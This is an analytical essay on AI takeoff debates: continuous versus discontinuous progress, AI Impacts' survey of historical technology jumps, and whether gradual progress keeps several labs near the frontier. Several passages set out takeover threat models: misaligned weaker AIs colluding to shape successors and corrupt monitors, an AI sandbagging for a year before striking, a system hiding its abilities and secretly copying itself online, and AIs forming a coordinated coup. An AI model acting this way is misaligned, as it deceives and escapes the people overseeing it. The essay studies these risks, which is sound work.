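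A commenter on Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* objected that an AI too weak to win has no reason to rebel. It might join the older systems, quietly try to make later ones share its aims, and wait. If the way people build AI usually makes it misaligned, most of the monitors will eventually be misaligned too, and people can't easily use them to catch the rest. The commenter agreed that a continuous takeoff gives more warning, because some weak systems will presumably rebel too early. Barnett's argument therefore needs monitors that are trustworthy as well as nearly as capable as the systems they watch, and continuous progress only makes them capable enough.

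In February 2020, Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* sorted the meanings people had given "takeoff", which differed on points such as whether it is local or global, how long it lasts, what shape its curve has and whether it ends in a monopoly. About a week later, Sammy Martin's *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* focused on the difference between discontinuous progress and fast but continuous progress. Martin defines a discontinuity as a sudden step in what AI can do, or in how quickly its abilities grow. Progress along a single accelerating curve can become extremely fast without either kind of step.

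Martin was partly answering the philosopher William MacAskill, who had said on a podcast that many prominent people no longer made Bostrom's arguments about an intelligence explosion, and that the newer arguments, such as those in *What failure looks like*, shared little with them except the conclusion. Martin thought that people had only become less confident in one assumption. In the old argument, AI surpassing people at everything relevant, including AI research, is enough to cause very rapid growth. Christiano accepted that but disagreed about the years before that point, when he expected AI to already be speeding up research noticeably. Under both views, a superhuman AI could improve itself explosively if somebody dropped it into a world with no other AI.

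This reconciles the arguments about growth convincingly. It does less to reconcile the arguments about danger, because a single AI that seizes power and an economy that drifts out of control call for different precautions.

To explain why technologies usually improve continuously, Martin wrote that progress tends to be smooth when many people work on a problem from different angles, because somebody can usually get fairly good results without the last few innovations. Guns improved that way for centuries. By contrast, few people were working on powered flight, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. On this account, having many competitors is a *cause* of continuous progress. It is therefore circular to assume a crowded field in order to show that AI progress will be continuous, and then infer from continuity that the field will be crowded.

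Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguished the sudden emergence of AGI from an "explosive aftermath", a sudden transformation of its abilities once it exists. People had often discussed the two together and assumed that one depended on the other. But AGI could emerge gradually over a decade and then improve enormously in a few months, or emerge overnight and then improve slowly. According to an AI-generated abstract in an online bibliography, gradual emergence may leave "ample time" to address the risks. That conclusion may not be Garfinkel's own, and the distinction doesn't fully support it, because a decade to prepare helps much less if the serious dangers appear only in the aftermath.

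### The whole package in one passage

In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, explained to a much wider audience why the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano mattered. If takeoff is slow, he wrote, people will see that a terrifying revolution is under way before it becomes apocalyptic, and they will have time to test AIs slightly below human level and to involve governments. Many competing interests will decide the outcome, with "no real locus of control". If takeoff is fast, there will be little warning, alignment theory will have to be ready beforehand, and whoever has the first AI will have complete control over the process.

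Some of this comes straight from Christiano, and some of it goes well beyond the 2018 texts:

| Alexander's claim about a slow takeoff | What the 2018 texts had argued |
|---|---|
| People will see the revolution coming | Christiano said so directly |
| There will be time to test weaker AIs and bring in governments | Christiano said so, but expected the process to take only a few years |
| People need not get everything right ahead of time | Christiano warned that people could easily fail unless they prepared in advance |
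| No single agent will decide the outcome | Christiano's definition allowed growth inside one large firm, and Grace thought a takeover without a jump less likely but possible |

Alexander does not say how long a slow takeoff would last, which makes the second claim sound more reassuring than it was in 2018. The third claim depends on weaker AIs having the same faults as stronger ones, so that tests on the weaker ones are informative. The fourth claim has an exception for "a few big actors", namely the American and Chinese governments and perhaps the largest corporations, such as Google. These organizations are the most likely to build the most powerful AI, so the exception weakens the claim considerably. Alexander does not state that weaker AI will be widely used, but he assumes it when he imagines policymakers directing "an incoming slew of new technologies".

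He also drew practical advice from this combined scenario: the slower the takeoff people expect, the less they should work on getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should work on steering governments and companies. This is reasonable if gradual progress does bring visible warnings and many actors. But if misaligned systems hide their faults, the technical work remains just as urgent even when progress is gradual.

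In the same article, Alexander gives an example, on Yudkowsky's behalf, of how this could happen. Suppose an AI that wants to destroy humanity has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months, and thinks it needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to pretend for a year to be weaker than it is. Its real ability rises smoothly, while people see a year of disappointing economic growth followed by disaster. Alexander uses the example to explain why gradual progress might not show up in economic statistics, but it is equally a reason to doubt that gradual progress gives warning.

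### "Slow" and "smooth"

Several readers had objected to the word "slow" in 2018. One said that it suggested science fiction in which robots with human abilities have been walking around for decades, and proposed "moderate". Raemon suggested "smooth" and "sharp". Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, said he often summarized his own institute's position as "AGI destroys or saves the world within 5 years of being developed". In his view, MIRI and Christiano therefore disagreed less about months versus years than about whether something nearly as good as AGI would come first.

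The old names stayed in use, and Raemon returned to the subject in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024). Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time. But if takeoff is smooth, AI starts helping with AI research early, so superintelligence may well arrive sooner than it would after a sudden jump. Martin had made the same point in 2020, assuming that the research is equally difficult in both cases. Raemon feared that policymakers who were just starting to follow AI would hear "slow" and conclude that they had plenty of time.

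One person who replied had found a slow takeoff encouraging because they thought people could correct mistakes while AI gained power step by step. Another doubted that "smooth" was much better. Suppose that AI improves steadily as developers use more computing power, and that the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ calculations to train, while superintelligence takes 10³⁴, about three times as many. Developers might close that gap in a year. The takeoff would then be smooth but last only twelve months, even if it did not begin for decades.

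## The finished survey of 2020 and what it can show

The 2018 arguments rested partly on an unfinished survey by AI Impacts. In April 2020 AI Impacts published results for 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to the temperatures at which superconductors work. As before, the researchers measured each jump by how many years of progress it equaled at the earlier rate.

### How many jumps

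They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them of at least a hundred. Because one event can break several records at once, the 88 jumps came from only 63 events. Many of these were doubtful. If the early records are few or scattered, a new one will often fall a long way from any line drawn through them. Katja Grace therefore judged, for each jump, whether it fell clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend, and called those that did "robust". Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, listed ten events that caused robust jumps of more than a century:

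| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
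| 1918 | Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
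| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. On average, these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in a trend.

The 32% is something like an upper bound on how common jumps are in technology generally, because the sample favored likely cases. AI Impacts had collected about ninety suggestions of things that might have jumped, preferred the ones that looked promising, and still had about fifty that it had not examined or finished. The true rate could be higher than 32%, though, because the researchers studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. And an upper bound of 32% can't show that the true rate is "extremely low", as AI Impacts had put it on the 2018 page.

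Grace now wrote that jumps were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". She had taken the difficulty of finding good cases as a sign that few existed. After the team received better suggestions and came across jumps where it was not looking for them, she concluded that the earlier search had not been very effective. The more systematic method also picked up jumps that nobody would notice on a graph, and she was less sure that those mattered. One reader who returned to her post two years later was surprised by the number of cases, having remembered it as saying that "discontinuities barely happen at all".

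The survey also found that a trend had a robust jump of over a century about once in a thousand years, which would make one in any given thirty years about 3% likely. But that average includes long stretches of ancient history in which hardly anything changed. Someone who expects AI to change as much in a decade as other technologies did in centuries should give more weight to the 14% share of progress.

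### Sempere's fifty technologies

Nuño Sempere tried to get an estimate without the selection problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps, read up on each, and judged for himself whether it had jumped. He thought that 19 had, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 in 50, or roughly 10%.

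For the technologies with a big jump, he worked out how long the jump had taken to arrive, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning and leaving out printing. The average was 88 years, which implies a chance of about 1% a year. Multiplying this by the chance that a technology ever has a big jump gives about 0.1% a year for a technology one knows nothing else about. For AI he raised the figures to a 30% chance of ever having such a jump and 2% a year if it did, and said he had not done this in a principled way.

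Sempere suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many of them. A member of the AI Impacts team objected that some entries on the list were as broad as robotics and others as narrow as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so at least one of them may well have jumped even if jumps are rare. However, Sempere found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow entries. The same critic noted that AI Impacts had studied eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had marked seven of those as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three of the seven, all large and robust. That is somewhat more than the third he had guessed, though seven cases are too few to settle much. His 10% is probably the best single estimate available for an ordinary technology, though it rests on one person's reading of Wikipedia.

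He raised the odds for AI partly because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might itself have been a jump. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, while the largest language model a few months earlier had 17 billion. Others answered that GPT-3 performed about as well as the known relation between size and performance predicted, so any jump was in spending. One of them considered how big a jump in spending could be, imagining a secret project that spent $1 trillion on AI when ordinary projects cost about $100 million. That is 10,000 times as much, or a little over 13 doublings. OpenAI had estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every three and a half months, and at that pace 13 doublings take just under four years.

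By AI Impacts' ten-year standard, this project would not count as a jump. The commenter took that as a reason to expect no jumps in AI. By the same standard, AI progress could count as smooth even if one project were 10,000 times larger than any other in the world.

### Where the jumps occurred

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the pace of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them one of those changes coincided with a jump. In a typical case, the ceramic superconductor of 1987, the record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and afterwards rose by 5.7. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that somebody should check, but if it holds up, a jump is a warning that more fast progress is coming.

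The pace of progress can also change without any jump. The land speed record was rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year when jet-propelled cars arrived, and then it rose by 164 miles per hour each year. No single car was more than ten years ahead of the average progress across all records, because the new records came so close together. (AI Impacts did find a few moderate jumps against shorter trends.) A count of jumps can therefore miss a ninety-fold increase in the rate of progress, which is closer to what most people fear from a takeoff than a single jump is.

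AI Impacts also sorted the trends by what they measured. A "feature" is a good quality that isn't the product's purpose, such as a ship's length. A performance measure comes close to that purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more | Jumps of a century or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 73 | 32 |
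| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 4 |

This fits Christiano's expectation that usefulness improves smoothly when people are trying to improve it. But there are only six performance trends, and most of the jumps in features come from a few subjects. Two trends for the size of Royal Navy warships contain more than a dozen jumps, all of which disappear if ship size is assumed to follow a curve that keeps accelerating instead of growing by a steady percentage. The four trends for tall structures had between five and eight jumps each. Grace said she had not yet investigated the direct question of whether trends jump less when more people work on them.

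The survey included two trends in AI, and neither had a jump ten years ahead of the trend. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and convinced many researchers of the value of deep learning, was also only a few years ahead, though its trend was extrapolated from just two earlier years of the same contest. Grace thought two trends were too few to say whether AI resembles other technologies.

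### The atomic bomb

Grace's 2015 figures had implied a jump of about 6,000 years in explosive power per unit of weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* put the jump at around 7,000 years, and at more than 3,000 under every other trend the researchers tried. It attributed the size of the jump to the huge gap between nuclear and chemical energy, not directly to the chain reaction that Yudkowsky had used as his example.

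AI Impacts found no clear sign, however, that nuclear weapons were cheaper explosives than conventional ones. A bomb of the type dropped on Nagasaki cost about $335 million to make, in 2014 dollars, and exploded with the force of roughly 20,000 tons of TNT, or about $16,800 per ton. TNT would have cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920. Dividing the whole cost of the wartime project among the nine bombs built by the end of 1946 raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 per ton. AI Impacts warns that the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, and that it had no long series of prices against which to measure a jump.

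No other country was close to having an atomic bomb in 1945. Soviet physicists had begun research during the war, but according to RussianSpaceWeb, their government officially approved a bomb only after the first American test. The United States was the only country with the weapon until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. If the metric people cared about was the cost of an explosion, progress in 1945 was unremarkable on it, and a monopoly followed anyway.

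According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, a few years before nuclear weapons were used, even physicists did not generally think they were possible. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* attributes the sudden spending on them to the United States trying to build them almost as soon as it realized they were feasible. A small circle of scientists and officials then had several years' notice, but secrecy kept almost everyone else from knowing. Within the project, estimates of the bomb's power varied widely, and some scientists expected it to fail altogether.

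### The missile of 1957

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Until then, aeroplanes had been the fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic, and the fastest one in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* averaged 288 knots. The R-7 probably flew at about 10,000 knots. AI Impacts was unsure of the exact speed, but calculated that any missile able to cross the ocean would have been more than a century ahead of the previous trend.

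The reason is that a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. On a flat Earth with no air, the greatest range is

range = speed² / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second every second. The shortest hop across the Atlantic is about 1,600 miles, or 2,600 kilometres, which requires a launch speed of about 5 kilometres per second. At the best launch angle, the missile then moves forward at about 7,000 knots. A missile slower than this falls into the sea and leaves the record unchanged, so the first one to arrive has to be many times faster than any aeroplane.

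Grace pointed out that somebody watching the trends could have predicted this. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes, so the record was bound to jump once they were fast enough to cross an ocean. The jump made by the 1919 flight had a similar cause. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, and if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903 it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. By the time aeroplanes had the range, they had been getting faster for sixteen years.

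Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* describes American air force leaders in the 1940s who recognized the missile's potential but also saw it as a challenge to the manned bomber. They called missiles a supplement to aeroplanes and expected long-range bombing to rely on bombers for another ten years. This forecast suited them, but they were about right on the timing.

The R-7 also had a close rival in the American Atlas missile. According to RussianSpaceWeb, an American company began the project that led to Atlas in April 1946, around the time the Soviet government started its own large missile programme. Atlas first launched in 1957, the same year as the R-7. The Soviet lead gave less of an advantage than the 500-year jump suggests. According to New Space Economy, the R-7 took up to 20 hours to prepare, its launch sites were too big to hide from spy planes, and better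 designs soon replaced it.

### The Atlantic telegraph

Before 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, the first cable was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at past rates for a 140-character message, and its 1866 successor was another jump of 1,335 years. Telegraphs already worked on land, and the researchers had expected a metric limited to ocean crossings to be more likely to jump, because it excludes every technology that can't cross an ocean.

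Whether the telegraph was faster than a ship depended on the length of the message. Queen Victoria's 98 words took about 16 hours to send, and Grace estimated that a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words. The signals were so weak that operators had to repeat and confirm them. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast the Trans Atlantic Telegraph* (2018) describes an engineer who raised the voltage to solve this and destroyed the cable's insulation. The line went dead within weeks.

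Cyrus Field, an American businessman, seems to have led all five attempts to lay a transatlantic cable. He put in his own money, and kept raising more and forming companies when others lost interest. Grace thought his persistence might have brought fast communication across the Atlantic years earlier. His nearest competition was the steamship, since nothing in her account suggests that another promoter was close behind him.

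Field worked in public, unlike the makers of the atomic bomb. The Durango Herald reports that he and his partners founded the Atlantic Telegraph Company in 1856 and began laying cable the next year with the backing of the American and British governments. Anyone who read a newspaper could have known that a transatlantic telegraph might soon exist. It was much harder to know whether it would work, since even the team disagreed about how signals travel along very long cables.

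### What the survey did not record

The bomb, the missile and the telegraph all appear in the results as robust jumps of more than a century. The bomb had no close rival and little public warning, the missile had a close rival and a good deal of warning, and the telegraph had no close rival but plenty of publicity. The size of a jump evidently does not determine whether there is a close rival or whether the public has warning.

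AI Impacts had suggested that a jump in AI would make surprises and large shifts in power more likely, but it did not test this on its own 63 events. For each jump, it recorded the size, the kind of metric, whether the jump departed clearly from the trend, and anything interesting about the circumstances. It did not routinely record how far behind the next competitor was, or who had predicted the event and when.

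The missing second-best results matter even more for smooth trends, because the many-actors claim is about what happens when progress is gradual. Testing it would require knowing whether rivals stayed closer together in fields like particle accelerators, which improved without any jump of ten years' progress, than in bridge building. The survey tracked only the best result at each date, so someone would have to collect the second-best results from the same histories. Until then, a low rate of jumps does not directly support either the many-actors claim or the early-warning claim.

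A trend line drawn afterward also doesn't show that anyone was warned at the time. In *Description vs simulated prediction* (2020), Rick Korzekwa, one of the survey's researchers, acknowledged that the team had disagreed about whether it was trying to describe how technology progressed or to work out what a forecaster could have predicted beforehand. A researcher in 2019 could compile a record of transatlantic speeds that no one had in 1957.

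The same progress can also look gradual to some people and sudden to others. A contributor to Astral Codex Ten noted that the people building AlphaGo saw it improve step by step, while the public saw an instant leap on the day it beat the champion Lee Sedol. One critic of the research on jumps suggested asking whether progress in large ships had been continuous for the Aztecs. European shipbuilders had improved their vessels for generations, but the Aztecs, across the ocean, got no warning from that progress.

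### First versions

The closest anyone at AI Impacts came to the question of warning was two years later, in Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*. He described four regularities that he had noticed in major inventions:

1. The first version is nearly always of very little practical use.
2. Improvement is very fast after that.
3. Less famous but notable advances usually come shortly before the big one, often after a long period of stagnation.
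4. Experts disagree about which methods will work right up until one does.

The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin made too little to save the first patient, and the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. Korzekwa attributes this to inventors giving up everything they don't need to reach a milestone. To get a bomber across the ocean in 1919, for example, its builders needed range but not room for bombs.

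Progress can speed up after a new technology arrives. The speed of crossing the Atlantic doubled in about 300 years under sail, doubled in about 50 under steam, and doubled twice in less than 40 by air. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and every six months for more than fifteen years after the laser was invented in 1960.

If AI follows the same course, people will see a crude version of each important ability before a dangerous one, which gives some support to the early-warning claim. The interval may be short, though, and the third and fourth patterns make the warning harder to interpret. Doubts about penicillin's chemistry and medical value delayed its development by about ten years, even though the discovery was public. A crude first version may lead people to dismiss a technology just before it improves quickly.

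Korzekwa's clearest exception is the atomic bomb. Its builders were short of uranium and plutonium, worked in secret, and needed a usable weapon soon, so they solved the practical problems before testing anything. He thought a multi-billion-dollar effort by a state could likewise produce an AI ability whose first version was already a major global risk. Under those conditions, outsiders would never see a weak prototype.

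Korzekwa had not checked the patterns rigorously, and thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of them was mostly wrong. His examples also came mainly from the list of suspected jumps, so technologies that improved without a distinct first version are under-represented. One reader suggested that AI might turn out to be more like ships and buildings than like lasers, with each system a larger copy of an existing one. Korzekwa agreed that there may be no clear "first version" of an AI that changes the world. People waiting for a crude prototype as their signal might then never see one, because each new system would seem only slightly better than the last.

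## Whether gradual progress keeps many labs near the frontier

The usual argument for expecting several labs near the frontier starts from gradual progress. If AI improves in small steps, a slightly worse system exists shortly before the most powerful one does, and whoever owns it can compete with the leader. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on a reader's wiki, gives a similar reconstruction of Christiano's position, in which the runners-up will have almost equally capable AI and so can fight back fairly effectively.

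### One lab can own both systems

Gradual progress implies at most that a slightly worse system exists, and the leading lab may own that one too. In his basic argument, Christiano wrote that "we" would have such a system first, which leaves the owner open. In his answer to the argument about training costs, he wrote that "someone else" could train a slightly worse AI first. The many-actors claim depends on this stronger statement, which he justified by arguing that investors would have paid a rival to build the cheaper system some months earlier.

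When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky described one possibility among many in which each AI has a slightly worse predecessor, but one lab owns nearly all of these systems and its rivals own none. A lab such as DeepMind uses an AI on a dozen internal experiments, where it helps a little with building smaller AIs. The lab sets the next version to work on itself and gets an AI that is substantially better at building AIs. The excited staff give the project ten times as much computing time and decide not to alert anyone outside. The resulting system is general enough to realize that it should hide its abilities, and it secretly builds a successor elsewhere on the internet.

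A milder case had already occurred in protein folding, where DeepMind had built both AlphaFold 2 and its predecessor, the first AlphaFold. Yudkowsky argued against the gradualists that nobody else had a system 90% as good. Christiano said he had no idea how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that AlphaFold 2 was not worth much money. He expected it to be easier to leap ahead in areas where people had spent little money than where they had spent a lot.

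He thought that pulling ahead would be hard, though still possible, once companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky accepted part of this, agreeing that it is hard to beat TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to a chip with 50% better transistors. Both agreed that heavy spending tends to keep rivals close, but they disagreed about whether the decisive kind of AI would come from the part of the industry that was spending heavily.

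### What a lead is worth

Whether a rival is "close" depends on the pace of progress as well as on the calendar. Suppose the second lab follows the same path as the first, L months later, and the ability of the best system doubles every D months. In L months the leader gets through L/D doublings, so its system is

2^(L/D)

times as capable as its rival's. A lead of six months gives:

| Ability doubles every | Doublings in six months | Leader's advantage |
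|---|---|---|
| Four years | 1/8 | 1.09 times |
| Year | 1/2 | 1.41 times |
| Four months | 1 1/2 | 2.83 times |

At the slowest pace, buyers would hardly notice the difference between the two labs' products. At the fastest, the same six-month lead gives the leader nearly three times the rival's ability. To stay within a factor of 1.5 of the leader, a rival can be 28 months behind if ability doubles every four years, but only about ten weeks behind if it doubles every four months.

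The advantage also grows during a smooth acceleration, even if neither lab makes a jump. Christiano had mentioned doubling times for AI research of 12 months, then 6, then 3. With those doubling times and a fourth of 1.5 months, a lab with a constant six-month lead is 1.4 times as capable as its rival at the end of the first doubling, 2 times at the end of the second, 2.8 times at the end of the third and 4.8 times at the end of the fourth.

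Christiano himself said that a twelve-month lead could become like having aeroplanes thirty years early. World output has recently been doubling about every 23 years, so thirty years is about 1.3 doublings. To fit that much growth into twelve months, output would have to double about every nine months. Output would then grow about 2.5-fold during the lead, but that probably understates the advantage he had in mind. A country with aeroplanes in 1873, thirty years before the Wright brothers flew, would have had a weapon nobody else could counter.

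The formula can be too reassuring, because it treats ability as a smooth quantity when some tasks are all or nothing. It also assumes L stays the same while D falls. Daniel Kokotajlo made the same assumption in 2019 and later decided it had ruined his argument.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo wrote *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* because he had several times heard people dismiss the idea of a single project taking over as a relic of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's thinking. AI Impacts republished it in September 2019. By "soft takeoff" he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, from January 2021, restates the argument more carefully and then criticizes it. He had argued that a thirty-year lead was enough for a takeover in the industrial era but probably not in earlier centuries,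 so the lead needed gets shorter as progress gets faster. In a soft takeoff, a lead of between four months and three years would be enough. He argued that leads this short are fairly common today, that there could well be one in AI, and that the leader would have a reasonable chance of keeping it for the few years the takeoff lasts.

For the last step, Kokotajlo listed what shortens a lead and what lengthens it. A project that refuses to sell its discoveries loses income, and competitors who do sell may overtake it. Its secrets may also get out through spies, hackers, leaks and employees who leave. But a project that keeps its discoveries secret is the only one able to use them. A big company can also lobby for regulations that keep newcomers out, the best-known project finds it easier to attract talent and money, and a product with more users brings in more data. He judged that the factors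 lengthening a lead were, if anything, a little stronger.

An obvious objection is that nobody gained a decisive advantage during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo answered that spies and imitators then had decades to take ideas from a whole economy, whereas in a soft takeoff one corporation could keep the important ideas to itself, and its rivals would have only a few years or months to get them.

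### The mistake

Many readers had attacked the last step, but Kokotajlo thought they had all missed its flaw. He had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas. Suppose the world makes 10 public discoveries a year, and the leading project also has 30 secret ones. Its rivals would need three years to catch up to its current position, so it has a three-year lead. If everyone then speeds up tenfold, public discoveries arrive at 100 a year, and rivals can make up for the project's 30 secrets in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 300 secrets.

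Kokotajlo compared competing projects to two identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind, just as a project's lead in time stays the same if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. Public knowledge is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration, the distance between the cars grows only a little, and the gap in seconds becomes much smaller. He concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

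In the formula, faster progress makes D smaller, so each month of lead is worth more. But if most progress is public, L shrinks too. When everyone speeds up tenfold, L and D both fall to a tenth, so L/D and the leader's advantage stay the same. This preserves much of the gradualist's intuition, as long as most progress is in fact public.

One reader asked whether the ability to take over the world might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. "Maybe," Kokotajlo replied. He called his model "a bit janky" and thought it would help to find data on whether the lead needed for a takeover really had fallen in step with the growing number of ideas. Another reader objected that the post's central claim survived, since a soft takeoff could still end with one winner. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but he thought the argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because of an automatic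 force that works against a single winner whenever many projects share in the progress.

### How much of the progress happens in one place

Kokotajlo kept an exception for a takeoff in which progress is concentrated. He thought that if 30% of the strategically important research happened inside one corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. The invented numbers can be used to check this. Let public discoveries arrive at 100 a year, start the leader with its 30 secrets, and let it keep everything it finds:

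| Leader's share of all discoveries | Secrets after three years | Lead after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | 8 months |
| 30% | 159 | 19 months |
| 50% | 330 | 40 months |

Kokotajlo's historical comparison puts the lead needed for a takeover at 300 secrets, which is thirty years of discoveries at the old pace or three years at the new one. A corporation with 30% of the discoveries would need a little over six years to collect that many. If progress were 100 times faster than the old pace instead of 10 times, it would need about eight months. His 30% is therefore plausible for a very fast takeoff but looks too low for a mild one. The calculation somewhat understates the leader's advantage, because in Kokotajlo's own model a project with more ideas also finds new ones faster.

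The table suggests that the many-actors claim depends much more on where progress comes from than on whether it is smooth. All the figures are for perfectly smooth progress, but the leader's three-year lead mostly disappears with a share of 10% and gets longer with a share of 50%.

Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company that takes over the American government through lobbying, activism and some "skullduggery", with better technology for all three. Usually, the company's own AI systems would already have taken it over. In that case, having several strong countries is little protection, because the company does not have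 to defeat them one at a time from outside.

By 2021 Kokotajlo had also become less interested in which project would win. He thought the most likely disaster was close to Christiano's second scenario, in which many AI systems fail together. He described it as a coup in which powerful systems in different places decide that the time has come and form a coalition where AIs make the decisions. This could happen as easily with ten equally advanced labs as with one.

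### Leaks, sales and investors

Rivals can catch up by stealing the leader's work, by buying from it, or by raising enough money to repeat it. One reader of Kokotajlo's review pointed out that stealing might not speed up along with the technology, because people would still recruit spies, change jobs and gossip at the usual pace. If each discovery stays secret for a year, a lab that makes 10 a year has 10 secrets at any time, and a lab that makes 100 a year has 100. The lab's lead then stops shrinking, and each month of it becomes more valuable. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter, but was unsure whether it could outweigh the effect he had missed. He did say that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely in a takeoff than in the past.

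A lab that sells access to its best system earns money for the next one, but it also shows rivals what is possible and roughly how well it works. It could protect the secret by keeping the system to itself, but it would then give up the income. The many-actors claim depends partly on how long a leader can keep its system private, which depends on whether investors will fund the lab without sales. If they will, the pressure Kokotajlo described from rivals who sell becomes much weaker.

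Investors can close gaps between labs by funding the second-best one, as Christiano expected, but they can also widen them by preferring the best. He and Yudkowsky discussed the chip company Nvidia, which Christiano said was selling its processors at about ten times their cost because of its lead over competitors. Yudkowsky remarked that this didn't look like the world Christiano described, in which large profits quickly attract rivals. Christiano answered that the lead had not been worth much until recently, because Nvidia had sold few processors for anything but games. He predicted that the markup would shrink as Google and others caught up, and that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He admitted that he had lost the same bet over the previous year, when Nvidia rose 70% and his other semiconductor shares rose 50%.

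This was a poor prediction. Nvidia remained by far the largest seller of AI chips in the years that followed, and its profits grew enormously. One company's success does not refute a general rule, and a lead in chips may last longer than a lead in AI models because each generation of chips takes years to design and manufacture. But Nvidia is a clear example of a company that kept its lead for years even though the profits were huge, its competitors were rich and the goal was no secret. Its lead did little to reduce the number of AI labs, because it sold chips to most of them.

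Another reader of the review argued that labs would lead in different abilities. Each ability has its own easy early discoveries, and labs that start with different strengths will make them in a different order. On this view, one lab might have a broad advantage across most abilities, while another has a "tall" one, an overwhelming lead in a single very important ability. Rankings based on average ability would then show a tight race even if one lab were far ahead at, for example, breaking into computers. The same reader thought software was especially prone to this because it takes so little effort to turn a new idea into a working system.

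Several competitors that share a lead can also overwhelm everyone else. Another person replying to Kokotajlo gave the example of the European empires. Britain never ruled the world, but the few countries with the best technology did "kinda stomp on" the rest. If five labs in two countries stay within weeks of one another, the race between them is multipolar, but most governments may still have no say in the outcome.

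Kokotajlo has since turned to policies that would change these conditions. According to Lawfare, which interviewed him, he is a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project and wrote the roadmap "AI 2040" with many co-authors. In it, the United States and China adopt great transparency about AI research to prevent a race. By the reasoning of his 2021 review, this would also shrink leads by making secrets public.

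### How long rivals have to catch up

In his *Takeoff speeds report*, which he presented as a draft in March 2023, Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, reasoned that a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world. Other things being equal, that means fewer relevant actors and a higher chance that one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage. This argument depends on how long takeoff lasts, so a smooth takeoff of a few months gives rivals no more time than a sudden one of the same length.

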